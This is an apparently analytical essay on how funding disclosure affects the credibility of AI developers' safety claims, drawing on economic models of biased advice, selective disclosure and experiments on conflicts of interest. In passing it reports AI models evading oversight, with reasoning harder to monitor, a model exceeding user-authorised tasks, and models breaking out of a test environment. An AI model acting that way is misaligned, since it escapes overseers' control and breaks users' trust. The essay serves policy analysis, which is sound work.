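| True safety of the model | What an aligned developer reports | What a biased developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.12 | The exact figure, which outsiders believe | "Moderate"; outsiders act on 0.22 |
| 0.12 to 0.22 | The exact figure, which outsiders believe | "High"; outsiders act on 0.62 |
| 0.22 to 0.42 | "Moderate"; outsiders act on 0.22 | "High"; outsiders act on 0.62 |
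| 0.42 to 1 | "High"; outsiders act on 0.62 | "High"; outsiders act on 0.62 |

An aligned developer with a very dangerous model can tell outsiders exactly how dangerous it is, but if its model is almost perfectly safe, the best it can do is get them to act on an estimate of 0.62. Even a report of "moderate" becomes less informative, because some developers who give it are hiding a terrible result.

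OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September included both favorable and unfavorable safety results. As Tom's Hardware reported, OpenAI said that misaligned outcomes on one internal benchmark had fallen from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4% with Astra. It also said that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of its ability to evade oversight. A reader who suspects OpenAI of wanting to reassure should give more weight to the second statement, because a developer with that bias would have preferred to leave it out. The 3.4% figure may still be correct, but the announcement alone cannot fully convince that reader.

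Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, points out that Morgan and Stocken's aligned adviser can credibly report only news so bad that a biased adviser would never report it. The range of such news is no wider than the bias. If outsiders suspected a bias of only 0.05, an aligned developer could credibly report exact figures only for models in the lowest twentieth of the scale. If the scale had no bottom, because things could always be worse, no such range would exist.

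Blanes i Vidal therefore built a different model, in which some analysts tell the truth and others inflate their forecasts. Investors still react more to bad news than to good, and the gap widens as they grow more suspicious. Analysts' records fit this model. When they forecast company earnings 10 cents a share above the consensus, actual earnings were on average only 2 cents above it, but when they forecast 10 cents below, earnings were 13 cents below. The share price rose by 0.15% on the day of the good news and fell by 0.7% on the day of the bad. Good news of this size did not move the price when it came from analysts whose past forecasts had mostly been too high, but raised it by 0.27% when it came from other analysts.

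Investors in that market could compare thousands of past forecasts with actual earnings, and nearly everyone agreed that the bias was towards optimism. AI safety claims have no such record, and there is less agreement about the direction of their bias. If outsiders suspect a developer of exaggerating danger by 0.30, the pattern in the table reverses. An aligned developer can then report exact figures for models above 0.78, and outsiders discount its warnings. Someone who shares Rolfes's suspicions should find an Anthropic warning less convincing than an Anthropic reassurance.

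People often say that an admission against the speaker's own interest deserves belief, but they can apply this rule only if they know what that interest is. For example, Anthropic's boast about Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities counts as an admission against interest only if the company fears regulation more than it wants customers who need those capabilities. Disclosing the company's funders could help readers judge which motive is probably stronger.

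### When outsiders know the size of the bias but not its direction

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared requiring an expert to reveal its bias with keeping the bias hidden. In many cases, both the expert and the listener do better when the bias is hidden. The more biased expert can then communicate more precisely, and the less biased one may also be able to if different experts lean in different directions.

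In the simplest example, a developer is equally likely to have a bias of *b* towards reassurance or *b* towards alarm. It can call its model's safety only "low" or "high", and outsiders respond by acting on *y*₁ or *y*₂. The developer makes whichever claim brings the response closer to its ideal, so it switches from "low" to "high" where its ideal is halfway between *y*₁ and *y*₂, which is ½ because the example is symmetrical. A reassuring developer's ideal is the true safety plus *b*, so it switches when safety reaches ½ − *b*. An alarmist developer switches at ½ + *b*. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) describes this as the general pattern for hidden biases: every expert uses the same messages, but their switching points differ by the gap between their biases.

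Outsiders hear each word half the time. The average safety of the models that developers call "low" is

*y*₁ = ½[(½ − *b*)² + (½ + *b*)²] = ¼ + *b*²,

and by symmetry *y*₂ = ¾ − *b*². Each response is therefore ¼ − *b*² away from the average of ½. The square of that distance is the claim's informativeness. Subtracting it from the original error of 1/12 leaves

1/12 − (¼ − *b*²)² = 1/48 + *b*²/2 − *b*⁴.

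If outsiders know the direction, two grades leave an error of 1/48 + *b*², which is larger than when the direction is hidden. At a bias of 0.15, the error is 0.032 with the direction hidden and 0.043 with it revealed. At 0.30, revealing the direction ends communication and returns the error to 0.083, while hiding it leaves an error of 0.058. With two grades, a hidden direction allows some communication at any bias below 0.50, twice the limit for a known direction.

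At a bias of 0.15, the developer's average loss is also lower if the direction of the bias stays hidden (0.034) than if outsiders learn it (0.066).

Outsiders who don't know the direction of the bias have no reason to correct claims either way, so the developer has no correction to offset. This makes an even more informative pattern possible, in which the developer names the figure it wants outsiders to act on. At a bias of 0.15, a claim of 0.60 is equally likely to come from a reassuring developer whose model is at 0.45 and an alarmist one whose model is at 0.75. The average of the two is 0.60, so outsiders do best by taking the claim at face value. They are usually wrong by 0.15, but nobody gains by changing behavior. Claims have to bunch together only near the ends of the scale, at 0.15 and 0.85. The average squared error is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or 0.018.

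Disclosure can help if the developer might have no bias. For example, the developer may be either aligned or biased by 0.30 towards reassurance. If disclosure reveals which it is, the average error is again 0.042. If the bias stays hidden and the developer uses two grades, the aligned developer switches to "high" at 0.38 and the biased one at 0.08. Outsiders then act on an estimate of 0.16 or 0.60, depending on the grade, and their average error is about 0.049.

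Finer equilibria may have a smaller error than the two-grade one. The lopsided equilibrium, in which bad news is reported exactly, has an average error of about 0.043, so disclosure is only very slightly better. But disclosure redistributes the error substantially. It cuts the error from 0.023 to 0 for people dealing with an aligned developer and raises it from 0.063 to 0.083 for people dealing with a biased one.

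| Possible biases, equally likely | Error if hidden, two grades | Error if hidden, finer pattern | Average error if revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 either way | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 0.15 either way | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| 0.30 either way | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0, or 0.30 towards reassurance | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.042 |

Hiding the bias can also help when both possible biases are in the same direction. With the earlier biases of 0.10 or 0.24 towards reassurance, two grades still work slightly better if outsiders don't know which bias applies, even though the developer now does.

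Disclosure can leave even a regulator who worries mainly about dangerous models worse informed. Although a developer known to favor reassurance gives precise bad news, one known to favor alarm gives vague bad news. With a bias of 0.15 in either direction, the average error for the least safe fifth of models is 0.048 if outsiders know the direction and 0.014 if they don't and take figures at face value.

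However, the case for hiding the direction of the bias holds only if outsiders consider both directions equally likely. If they thought reassurance was the likelier motive, the two kinds of exaggeration would no longer cancel out, and claims would again convey only grades instead of exact figures. Outsiders must also share the same uncertainty. In the dispute of September 2026, Rolfes and Mowshowitz held firm, opposing views of what the companies wanted. Unlike a single undecided reader, confident readers who disagree with one another would each apply a correction that might be wrong.

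### How reputation changes the claims

Outsiders who don't know a developer's motives can try to learn them from its record. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies how a person whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

Suppose a developer with interests opposed to the public's could gain $1 million by misleading people about each of ten minor models and $1 billion by misleading them about an eleventh. If one exposed lie would ruin its credibility, it will tell the truth about the ten minor models. An honest developer would have the same record, so outsiders couldn't use it to tell which kind of developer they were dealing with. They would still benefit from ten accurate claims, but the record would be least useful for judging the claim with the most money at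 stake.

Funding disclosure could help by showing when the temptation is greatest. The payment dates and revenue targets in a funder's contract would show this better than the funder's name, but Anthropic redacted those targets, among other terms.

Reputation can also distort what honest developers say. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models an adviser who gets an imperfect signal about which of two states is true and then advises a decision maker, who later learns the truth. A good adviser wants the best decision, while a bad one wants the same decision whatever the facts are. Both will advise again, so they want the decision maker to think well of them.

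For a developer, the two reports could be "safe" and "dangerous". Suppose outsiders think the developer is equally likely to be honest or biased. An honest developer reports its test results, which are right three times out of four, while a biased one always says "safe". If the developer says "safe" and the model turns out to be safe, the chance that the developer is honest falls from 50% to 43%, because biased developers give that report more often. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the chance falls to 20%. If the developer says "dangerous", outsiders become certain that it is honest, even if the warning later proves wrong.

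An honest developer with a safe model therefore has a reason to call it dangerous, because it may want outsiders to listen next year, when it has something more important to tell them. But as honest developers give more false warnings, outsiders learn less about the model from a warning. False warnings then do less immediate harm, which makes them more tempting. Morris proves that if future advice matters enough compared with the present decision, outsiders learn nothing from the adviser's report.

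Concern for reputation also has benefits in this model. Biased advisers sometimes tell the truth to protect their reputations, and decision makers learn something about which kind of adviser they have. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm from honest advisers' false reports depends on the stakes in each period. If disclosure fully revealed advisers' motives, honest advisers could report what they found without worrying about seeming biased, but biased advisers would have no reputation left to protect, so decision makers would lose the truthful reports they had been getting from them.

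Unbiased experts may distort their advice even when they will never advise again. Chung and Harbaugh analyze an expert who recommends one of two actions to a listener who may also do nothing. If the listener is unsure about the expert's bias, unbiased experts push the action that a biased expert would not recommend, because the listener finds that recommendation more persuasive.

A reader can't simply reverse this shading, because its direction depends on what people suspect. Honest developers have a reason to sound more worried than they are if people suspect them of false reassurance, and calmer than they are if critics convince the public that developers exaggerate danger. Morris notes that an honest adviser who might be mistaken for either of two opposite extremists can still tell the truth when there are only two possible reports. With more possible reports, claims would bunch in the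 middle. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, add that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the position that sounds biased to help their reputation.

Advisers who change their advice run a different risk, which is looking ignorant. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studies an adviser who gathers evidence about a fixed fact over time and may be unbiased or biased in either direction. If listeners have no information of their own, an unbiased adviser reports honestly and listeners follow the advice. Once their own information is good enough, this no longer holds. They may reject advice that never changes because it looks biased, and advice that changes suddenly because it makes the adviser look ignorant. When Anthropic raised its alignment-risk grade from "very low" for Fable 5 to "low" for Fable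 5.1, it gave outsiders a reason to think it wasn't bent on reassurance, but also a reason to doubt the earlier grade. Evidence that the company's funders had no say in either grade would make it easier for readers to treat the change as an ordinary response to new facts.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure is still most useful when it might show that a developer has little or no bias. A contract showing that a funder has no vote, cannot withhold money over a delayed launch and cannot cut off computing power would remove several reasons for suspicion. A disclosure that only proves a severe conflict where people had vaguely suspected some conflict may rightly make them more skeptical, but leave them with less information about the model.

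Revealing only the direction of a bias does the most damage when outsiders are evenly divided about that direction. If they already agree on it, the opposing exaggerations don't cancel out, so disclosing more carries less risk. A disclosure that shows large shareholdings but omits the loans, contracts and rival investments that pull the other way could make readers wrongly confident about the direction, and they would then adjust claims that were already accurate.

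The information also has to rest on more than the developer's word. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a lone expert would not volunteer the truth about its bias before giving advice. A strongly biased expert would rather pass as mildly biased, because listeners then respond more favorably to what it says. Listeners could try to reward candor by agreeing on a finer set of grades for advice from experts who admit a strong bias. But any reward large enough to make strongly biased experts honest would also lead mildly biased ones to claim a strong bias.

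In theory, when two experts compete to be hired by a decision maker, both may have reason to announce their true biases. In the simplest such arrangement, though, the decision maker has to ignore the hired expert's advice whenever the two announce different biases, and customers choosing between AI developers are unlikely to do that. Audited filings and legal penalties for false statements are more practical ways to make funding disclosures believable.

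Disclosure may also change how much evidence a developer offers along with its claims. In *Advisors with hidden motives*, Onuchic (2025) considers an adviser who can show a buyer evidence about a product and who profits more from some sales than from others. Forcing the adviser to reveal how much it profits from a sale may lead it to show more or less evidence. The effect depends on the curvature of the buyer's demand, meaning whether each further improvement in the buyer's opinion raises the chance of a sale by more or less than the one before.

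## What a developer's silence about test results says once its funders are known

When a developer's safety claim rests on verifiable evidence, which it can withhold but not fake, outsiders mainly struggle to interpret the results it doesn't publish. Knowing who funds the developer sometimes helps, but it can mislead outsiders who don't know whether the developer ran the test.

### How silence unravels

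Suppose a trusted laboratory certifies every AI model with a safety grade from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest), and each grade is equally likely. The developer learns its model's grade and can either publish the certificate or say nothing. It wants outsiders to think its model is as safe as possible, and outsiders know this.

Suppose outsiders assumed that a silent developer's model had the average grade of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would then publish their results. The average among the silent developers would fall to 2, so those with a 3 would do better to publish too. The average would then fall to 1.5, and developers with a 2 would publish. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and outsiders would treat silence as a 1. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both described this process, called unravelling, in 1981. It reveals every result without a law requiring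 disclosure, however biased the developer is.

But unravelling requires outsiders to know which way the developer leans. A developer that wanted to cause alarm would hide a 4 or a 5, and unravelling would start from the other end of the scale. If outsiders think both leanings are equally likely, unravelling never starts. The silent developers are then those that want to reassure and have a 1 or a 2, and those that want to alarm and have a 4 or a 5. Outsiders therefore go on assuming a 3, and two-fifths of developers keep their grades hidden. Funding information that showed which way each developer leans would lead them all to disclose their grades. With unverifiable claims, by contrast, revealing the leaning often did harm.

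Readers would learn nothing more from the size of a funder's stake in this setting. Onuchic shows that a seller who decides what to publish after seeing its evidence will publish all of it as long as buyers know that the seller profits from a sale, even if they don't know how much. A reader would need to know only that Amazon gains when people trust Claude.

Developers can also publish some results and leave out others. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2025) studies an expert who has verifiable data and whose bias could point either way. The expert can move the decision in the direction it wants by disclosing only selected true data, and some experts get exactly the decision they would have chosen themselves. Knowing the direction of the bias would also help here, because outsiders could then ask which omissions would suit the developer.

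### Untested models and costly reports

In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that a silent company may have nothing to show. If outsiders cannot tell whether a developer ran a test, one with a bad result can pass for one with no result. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what outsiders should then conclude. Applied to the five grades, it is

estimate after silence = [(1 − *q*) × 3 + *q* × *h* × *m*] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *h*],

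where *q* is the chance that the developer ran the test, *h* is the share of tested developers that hide their grade, and *m* is the average grade they hide. If half of developers run the test, those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and outsiders put a silent developer at about 2.6. If 90% run it, outsiders put a silent developer at about 1.7. A developer with a 2 then does better to publish, and only those with a 1 still hide.

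Two years earlier, Robert Verrecchia had shown that unravelling also stops if publishing is expensive. Suppose that publishing costs a developer as much as losing 1.2 grades in outsiders' opinion. Developers with a 5 publish, and once they have, those with a 4 do too. The silent developers now have grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2. A developer with a 3 would be left with 1.8 after the cost of publishing, so it stays silent. Outsiders then rate it a 2, even though it has a decent model and a legitimate reason not to publish.

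Publishing AI tests can have this drawback. A full account of a cybersecurity or biology test may show attackers which methods work, and details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model may help rivals. The proposal by Kolt and colleagues would reduce these risks by giving different groups different information. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive safety test results, and only governments would receive details of training. The general public would not necessarily see either, so it would still have to work out what a developer's silence means.

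A second source of evidence can lead a developer to publish more or less, depending on whether it costs money to publish results or to hide them. Kartik and colleagues find that when publishing costs money, a developer publishes less if someone else, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may publish evidence about the same model. Outsiders think too badly of a developer that stays silent to save money, and the developer can expect the other party's evidence to correct them for free. If hiding a result costs money, because an auditor might find it later, the developer publishes more. Outsiders then think too well of a silent developer, and the other party's evidence will probably lower their opinion anyway.

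### Knowing the bias but not whether a result exists

The draft paper *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) combines Dye's problem with uncertainty about bias. Safety is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer has a test result with probability *q* and otherwise knows no more than outsiders. Its bias has size *b*, which is at most 0.25, and is equally likely to be towards reassurance or alarm. It can publish the exact result or nothing.

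If outsiders don't know the direction of a developer's bias, they act on a figure of 0.50 when it publishes nothing. If a reassuring developer with a bias of 0.10 publishes, outsiders act on the true figure, which is 0.10 lower than it wants. Silence brings them closer to the figure it wants only if the true figure is between 0.30 and 0.50, so it hides those results. It publishes anything lower, because silence would make outsiders more confident than it wants by over 0.10. An alarmist developer with a bias of the same size hides results between 0.50 and 0.70.

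If a funding disclosure shows that the developer leans towards reassurance, outsiders become more suspicious of silence. At *q* = 0.9, they treat silence as if the result were 0.32 instead of 0.50. The developer then starts to publish results between 0.32 and 0.50, but it also starts to hide results between 0.12 and 0.30. The hidden band is as wide as before but lower on the scale, which is worse for a regulator who worries mainly about dangerous models. Outsiders also underrate the models of developers that have nothing to report, by 0.18 on average.

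A larger bias changes the balance because the range of hidden results reaches the bottom of the scale. At *b* = 0.25, a reassuring developer hides every result below 0.50 if outsiders don't know the direction of its bias. If they do know, they act on an estimate of 0.24 when the developer publishes nothing, and it can hide only results below 0.24. Outsiders gain more from the extra published results than they lose in accuracy on untested models.

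| Chance of having a result (*q*) | Bias (*b*) | Estimate after silence from a developer known to favor reassurance | Average squared error, direction hidden | Average squared error, direction revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.046 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.0430 | 0.0432 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.063 | 0.057 |

At *q* = 0.9, revealing the direction of the bias raises outsiders' error by 0.003 when the bias is 0.10 and lowers it by 0.027 when the bias is 0.25. Revealing it helps only if the bias is above about 0.17, or above about 0.23 at *q* = 0.5. When fewer developers have results, silence more often means a developer has nothing to report, so treating silence with suspicion helps outsiders less. Averaged over all biases up to 0.25, revealing the direction lowers the error by about 0.003 at *q* = 0.9 and raises it by about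 0.0005 at *q* = 0.5. The case for disclosure is therefore reasonably good for tests that nearly every developer runs, and weak for newer tests that many developers haven't tried.

Li and Liu also find that disclosure does less harm if outsiders already suspect the right direction of the developer's bias. But it can still do harm when outsiders know the bias is towards reassurance and are unsure only of its size, provided all the possible sizes are small. As with unverifiable claims, the developer would not reveal its bias voluntarily, because it always expects to do better if outsiders don't know it.

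### Why a seller with hidden profits runs more tests

So far we have assumed that luck determines whether the developer has a test result. In practice the developer decides how much to test, and Onuchic's main model shows how information about its finances could affect that decision. In the model, a seller has products that vary in quality and profitability, and buyers see neither. Before learning anything about a product, the seller commits to a rule for when it will show buyers its evidence.

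Suppose a product's quality and profit are unrelated, each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the chance of a sale equals the buyer's estimate of quality. The seller does best to show good evidence about its more profitable products and bad evidence about its less profitable ones, and otherwise to say nothing. When the seller is silent, the product is equally likely to be a poor one with a high profit or a good one with a low profit, so buyers assume a quality of 0.50. The more profitable products sell 62.5% of the time on average and the others 37.5%. Total sales are the same as if the seller had shown nothing, but its profit is an eighth higher because more of those sales are of the more profitable products.

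Buyers also learn from steering, even though it benefits the seller. If the tests are perfectly accurate, buyers find out the exact quality of half the products, and the average squared error of their quality estimates falls from 0.083 to 0.042.

Then a law makes the seller reveal its profit on every product. When the seller is silent about a product, buyers now think badly of it if it is highly profitable and well of it if it is unprofitable. Each product sells half the time on average, whatever rule the seller adopts. Since tests cost money and no longer increase the seller's income, it stops testing, and the buyers' error returns to 0.083.

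The result is different if sales don't rise in a straight line with buyers' opinion. If each improvement in opinion raises sales by more than the last, a seller whose profits are public shows all the evidence it has. If each improvement raises sales by less than the last, the seller shows none, even if testing is free.

Commitment matters because the rule sometimes requires the seller to publish evidence that loses it a sale, which it wouldn't do if it could decide after seeing the evidence. Without commitment, transparency about profits leads the seller to disclose everything it knows, because buyers treat silence as bad news (unravelling). But in the straight-line case the seller still has less reason to run tests, because good and bad results cancel out on average.

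A reputation for following the rule or a law requiring it can make the commitment believable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a framework that promises certain reports is roughly a commitment backed by law.

### Does a developer resemble this seller?

Some of OpenAI's announcements look like steering. In September 2026, OpenAI published a safety overview reporting that its new GPT-6 Astra was much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting hidden malicious instructions. The comparison favored the product it was launching over the one it was presumably replacing. Later that month, the company volunteered bad news about a model that would bring in no revenue, saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the tasks that users had authorized, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model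 over safety concerns*.

Causation may be reversed in the second case, since GPT-6.1 Astra earned nothing because OpenAI judged its results too poor to release the model. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra, a model it was selling, its highest rating for cybersecurity risk. A developer that chose its disclosures to help sales would publish that rating only if customers took it as proof of ability.

A list of funders would also reveal much less than the law in Onuchic's example. Amazon profits from Anthropic's success as a whole, so the size of its stake would not reveal which Claude model earns the most. Disclosing shareholders would therefore preserve most of the incentive to steer and the testing it motivates. The risk of losing those tests is greater with more detailed disclosures, such as one showing that a funder's payment depends on the launch of a particular model.

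Developers also have reasons to test that Onuchic's seller lacks. They need to find faults before customers do, they fear disasters, and the law requires some assessments. Transparency could still discourage optional tests that a developer runs mainly for publicity, but it probably wouldn't discourage the core safety tests.

### Late, missing and partial reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a short card later that month. It might have had bad test results, or it might have been slow to write up its results. Alphabet's ownership of Google DeepMind was already public, so funding disclosure would not have helped anyone choose between these explanations.

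OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks and that, as far as its authors knew, OpenAI had run no safety tests on it. They later added that the gap dated back to at least o3-pro in 2025. OpenAI might have tested Pro and kept the results private, or decided that Thinking's results covered both models, and this uncertainty is an example of Dye's problem.

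In its next system card, published in April, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power to answer each question. It added that it tests Pro separately in certain cases where the extra power could significantly change the risks. A reader who finds no Pro result for some danger can now assume that OpenAI probably didn't run the test, which they could not have learned from Microsoft's shareholding. They can then ask whether the proxy is good enough.

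It is unclear whether California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a separate report on Pro. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law requires a transparency report for "each released model", so the answer depends on whether a more powerful setting of the same model counts as another model.

Sometimes a developer has no adequate test to run. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's own policy this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the policy required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI concluded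 from indirect measures that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, and acknowledged that it had no definitive test. Readers may find the indirect measures too weak, but they know that OpenAI is not hiding a definitive result.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its obligations under SB 53, covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. The company said it would assess each new model for each danger and assign it one of three risk tiers. By mid-September it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has not explained the omission.

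The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published assessments under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says it contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, so readers had more reason to ask about loss of control than about any other danger.

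OpenAI may have assessed loss of control and disliked the result. Each tier requires certain precautions, so publishing a high one could have been costly as well as embarrassing. It may also have skipped the assessment in its hurry to launch, or done it and thought its existing system cards were enough.

Information about OpenAI's funders would make it more plausible that the company hid a bad result or did no assessment, but it would not help a reader tell which. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that OpenAI hid a bad result, 50% that it did no assessment, and 25% that it saw no need for a separate report. The reader then learns that an investor's next payment depends on quick releases, and decides that this doubles the odds of each of the first two explanations relative to the third. The chances become 29%, 57% and 14%. The reader now trusts OpenAI less but has learned little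 about whether a bad result exists.

A reader who believes that powerful and dangerous models impress investors might draw the opposite conclusion. On that view, OpenAI would have wanted to publish a high tier for loss of control, so its silence suggests that it had no such result.

The pattern of omissions is better evidence of why OpenAI was silent than its funding is. OpenAI published no tiers for any of the four dangers, including cyberattacks, for which it had already announced its most alarming rating under the older policy. A company hiding one bad result would more likely have published the other three tiers. The most likely explanation is therefore a general decision about reporting, although this leaves open whether OpenAI ever assessed loss of control, which the company could clarify in a sentence.

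Comparisons between developers also suggest that funding is a poor predictor of who publishes test results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on how well they test for risks, using public documents and a company survey. Google DeepMind, which has a single corporate parent, received a C+, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on outside investors. Alibaba Cloud, which also has a large parent company, received an F. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, though a panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades.

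The index also casts doubt on unravelling. Its reviewers marked xAI down for having no data on whether its models could carry out AI research, which is how the theory expects outsiders to respond to silence. Yet five of the nine developers still had a D- or an F for risk assessment in the index's fourth edition. Those developers may have bad results or none, or too few of their customers may care about the grades.

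### A list of tests compared with a list of funders

Li and Liu don't consider a duty to say which tests a developer has run, but one is easy to add to their model. Outsiders who hear nothing would then know whether the developer is withholding a result. The table compares this duty with a funding disclosure that reveals the direction of the bias perfectly, which no real list of funders could do. The figures are for a bias of 0.10 and a 90% chance that the developer has a result.

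| What outsiders believe at first | Average squared error with neither list | List of funders only | List of tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance and alarm are equally likely | 0.0107 | 0.0140 | 0.0107 | 0.0083 |
| Reassurance has an 80% chance | 0.0119 | 0.0140 | 0.0091 | 0.0083 |
| Reassurance is certain | 0.0140 | 0.0140 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |

The remaining 0.0083 comes from untested models, whose safety neither developers nor outsiders know. If outsiders suspect that a developer wants to reassure them, a list of tests keeps them from underrating untested models and keeps developers with bad results from passing as developers who ran none. A list of funders makes outsiders more suspicious of both kinds of developer. But if outsiders have no idea which way a developer leans, a list of tests changes nothing, because they already treat every silent developer as average.

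Funding information does better when the bias is much larger. At *b* = 0.25, if outsiders think the two directions of bias are equally likely, revealing the direction cuts their error from 0.046 to 0.019, and a list of tests again doesn't reduce it. If they think there is an 80% chance that the developer wants to reassure them, a list of funders or a list of tests alone cuts the error from 0.027 to about 0.02. At a product launch, most readers probably suspect that the developer wants to reassure them, so a list of tests is usually the better choice. The two lists also work well together, because unravelling requires outsiders to know both the direction of the developer's bias and whether it has a result.

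A developer could respond by not running tests whose results it fears. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, studies an adviser whose investigations nobody else can see. If the adviser can prove news that is better than people expected, it reveals everything it has learned. But it still influences them by choosing what not to find out, which Escudé describes as staying selectively ignorant. A list of completed tests would expose the gap only if readers could compare it with a fixed list of tests that every developer should run, and see "not done" beside each omission.

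OpenAI's framework provides such a list for its own models, so the Midas Project could notice that the tiers were missing. But SB 53 lets each developer write its own list. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that gets into trouble for missing an item has a reason to promise less next time, so a common list would work better than one that each company can shorten.

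The EU AI Act's rule on training-data summaries gives some idea of what to expect from a common duty. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that researchers had found 39 summaries and thought about 20 models still lacked one. About a third of the expected summaries were missing, but the duty allowed outsiders to count the missing ones and ask particular companies where they were.

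## How people who disclose a conflict, and people who hear it, behave in experiments

In the models of safety claims, developers choose their words strategically and outsiders correct for bias as well as the facts allow. Researchers have tested both assumptions by giving some people a financial reason to mislead others and varying whether those others are told. Most participants were students or members of the public playing for a few dollars, and none was an AI developer. But the researchers usually knew the right answers and chose at random who heard about the conflict of interest, so they could measure the effect of disclosure itself.

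### Jars of coins

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment that many later studies have built on. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* reports that 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as either advisers or estimators. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each contained between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value on a form, which the experimenter gave to an estimator, who then wrote down an estimate.

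Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their estimators were accurate, and the estimators knew this. The other advisers earned more the higher the estimate was relative to the true value. Some of their estimators learned about this conflict from a large, bold note directly under the suggestion, and the rest did not know about it.

The jars contained $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, because people tended to underestimate the coins' value. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration relative to unconflicted advice, from $3.68 to $7.68.

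The researchers also paid each of these advisers for an accurate private estimate of the coins' value. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, so poor judgment alone does not explain their suggestions. With disclosure, this gap was significantly larger.

Estimators who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they made larger errors than estimators who did not know. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they also earned less, while their advisers earned more. The same thing happened in a later experiment on house prices in Pittsburgh, in which advisers knew the prices of comparable homes and each house's value for tax purposes.

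### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Cain proposes two reasons why advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more. They may expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

Offsetting an expected discount is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that an adviser with no scruples who could earn more by exaggerating should have exaggerated as much as possible even when the conflict was secret. Most advisers evidently felt some restraint. In Kartik's model of lying costs, a dislike of lying helps keep reports close to the truth, and disclosure may weaken that dislike.

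Loewenstein and colleagues describe a test of each cause. In the first, many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure exaggerated more. A smaller group exaggerated less because they expected listeners to ignore obviously inflated advice. In the second, participants thought giving deliberately misleading advice was less unethical after disclosing a conflict. This supports the idea that disclosure makes people feel licensed to mislead, but it doesn't show how much of the extra $4 in the coin experiment came from that attitude.

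The listeners' errors probably have a different cause. People who hear a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, even when they know it is unreliable. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. Before answering, the students considered a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were told that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low one, and some that it was random. The rest received a vague warning that its source might have wanted to influence them. The figures strongly raised or lowered the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

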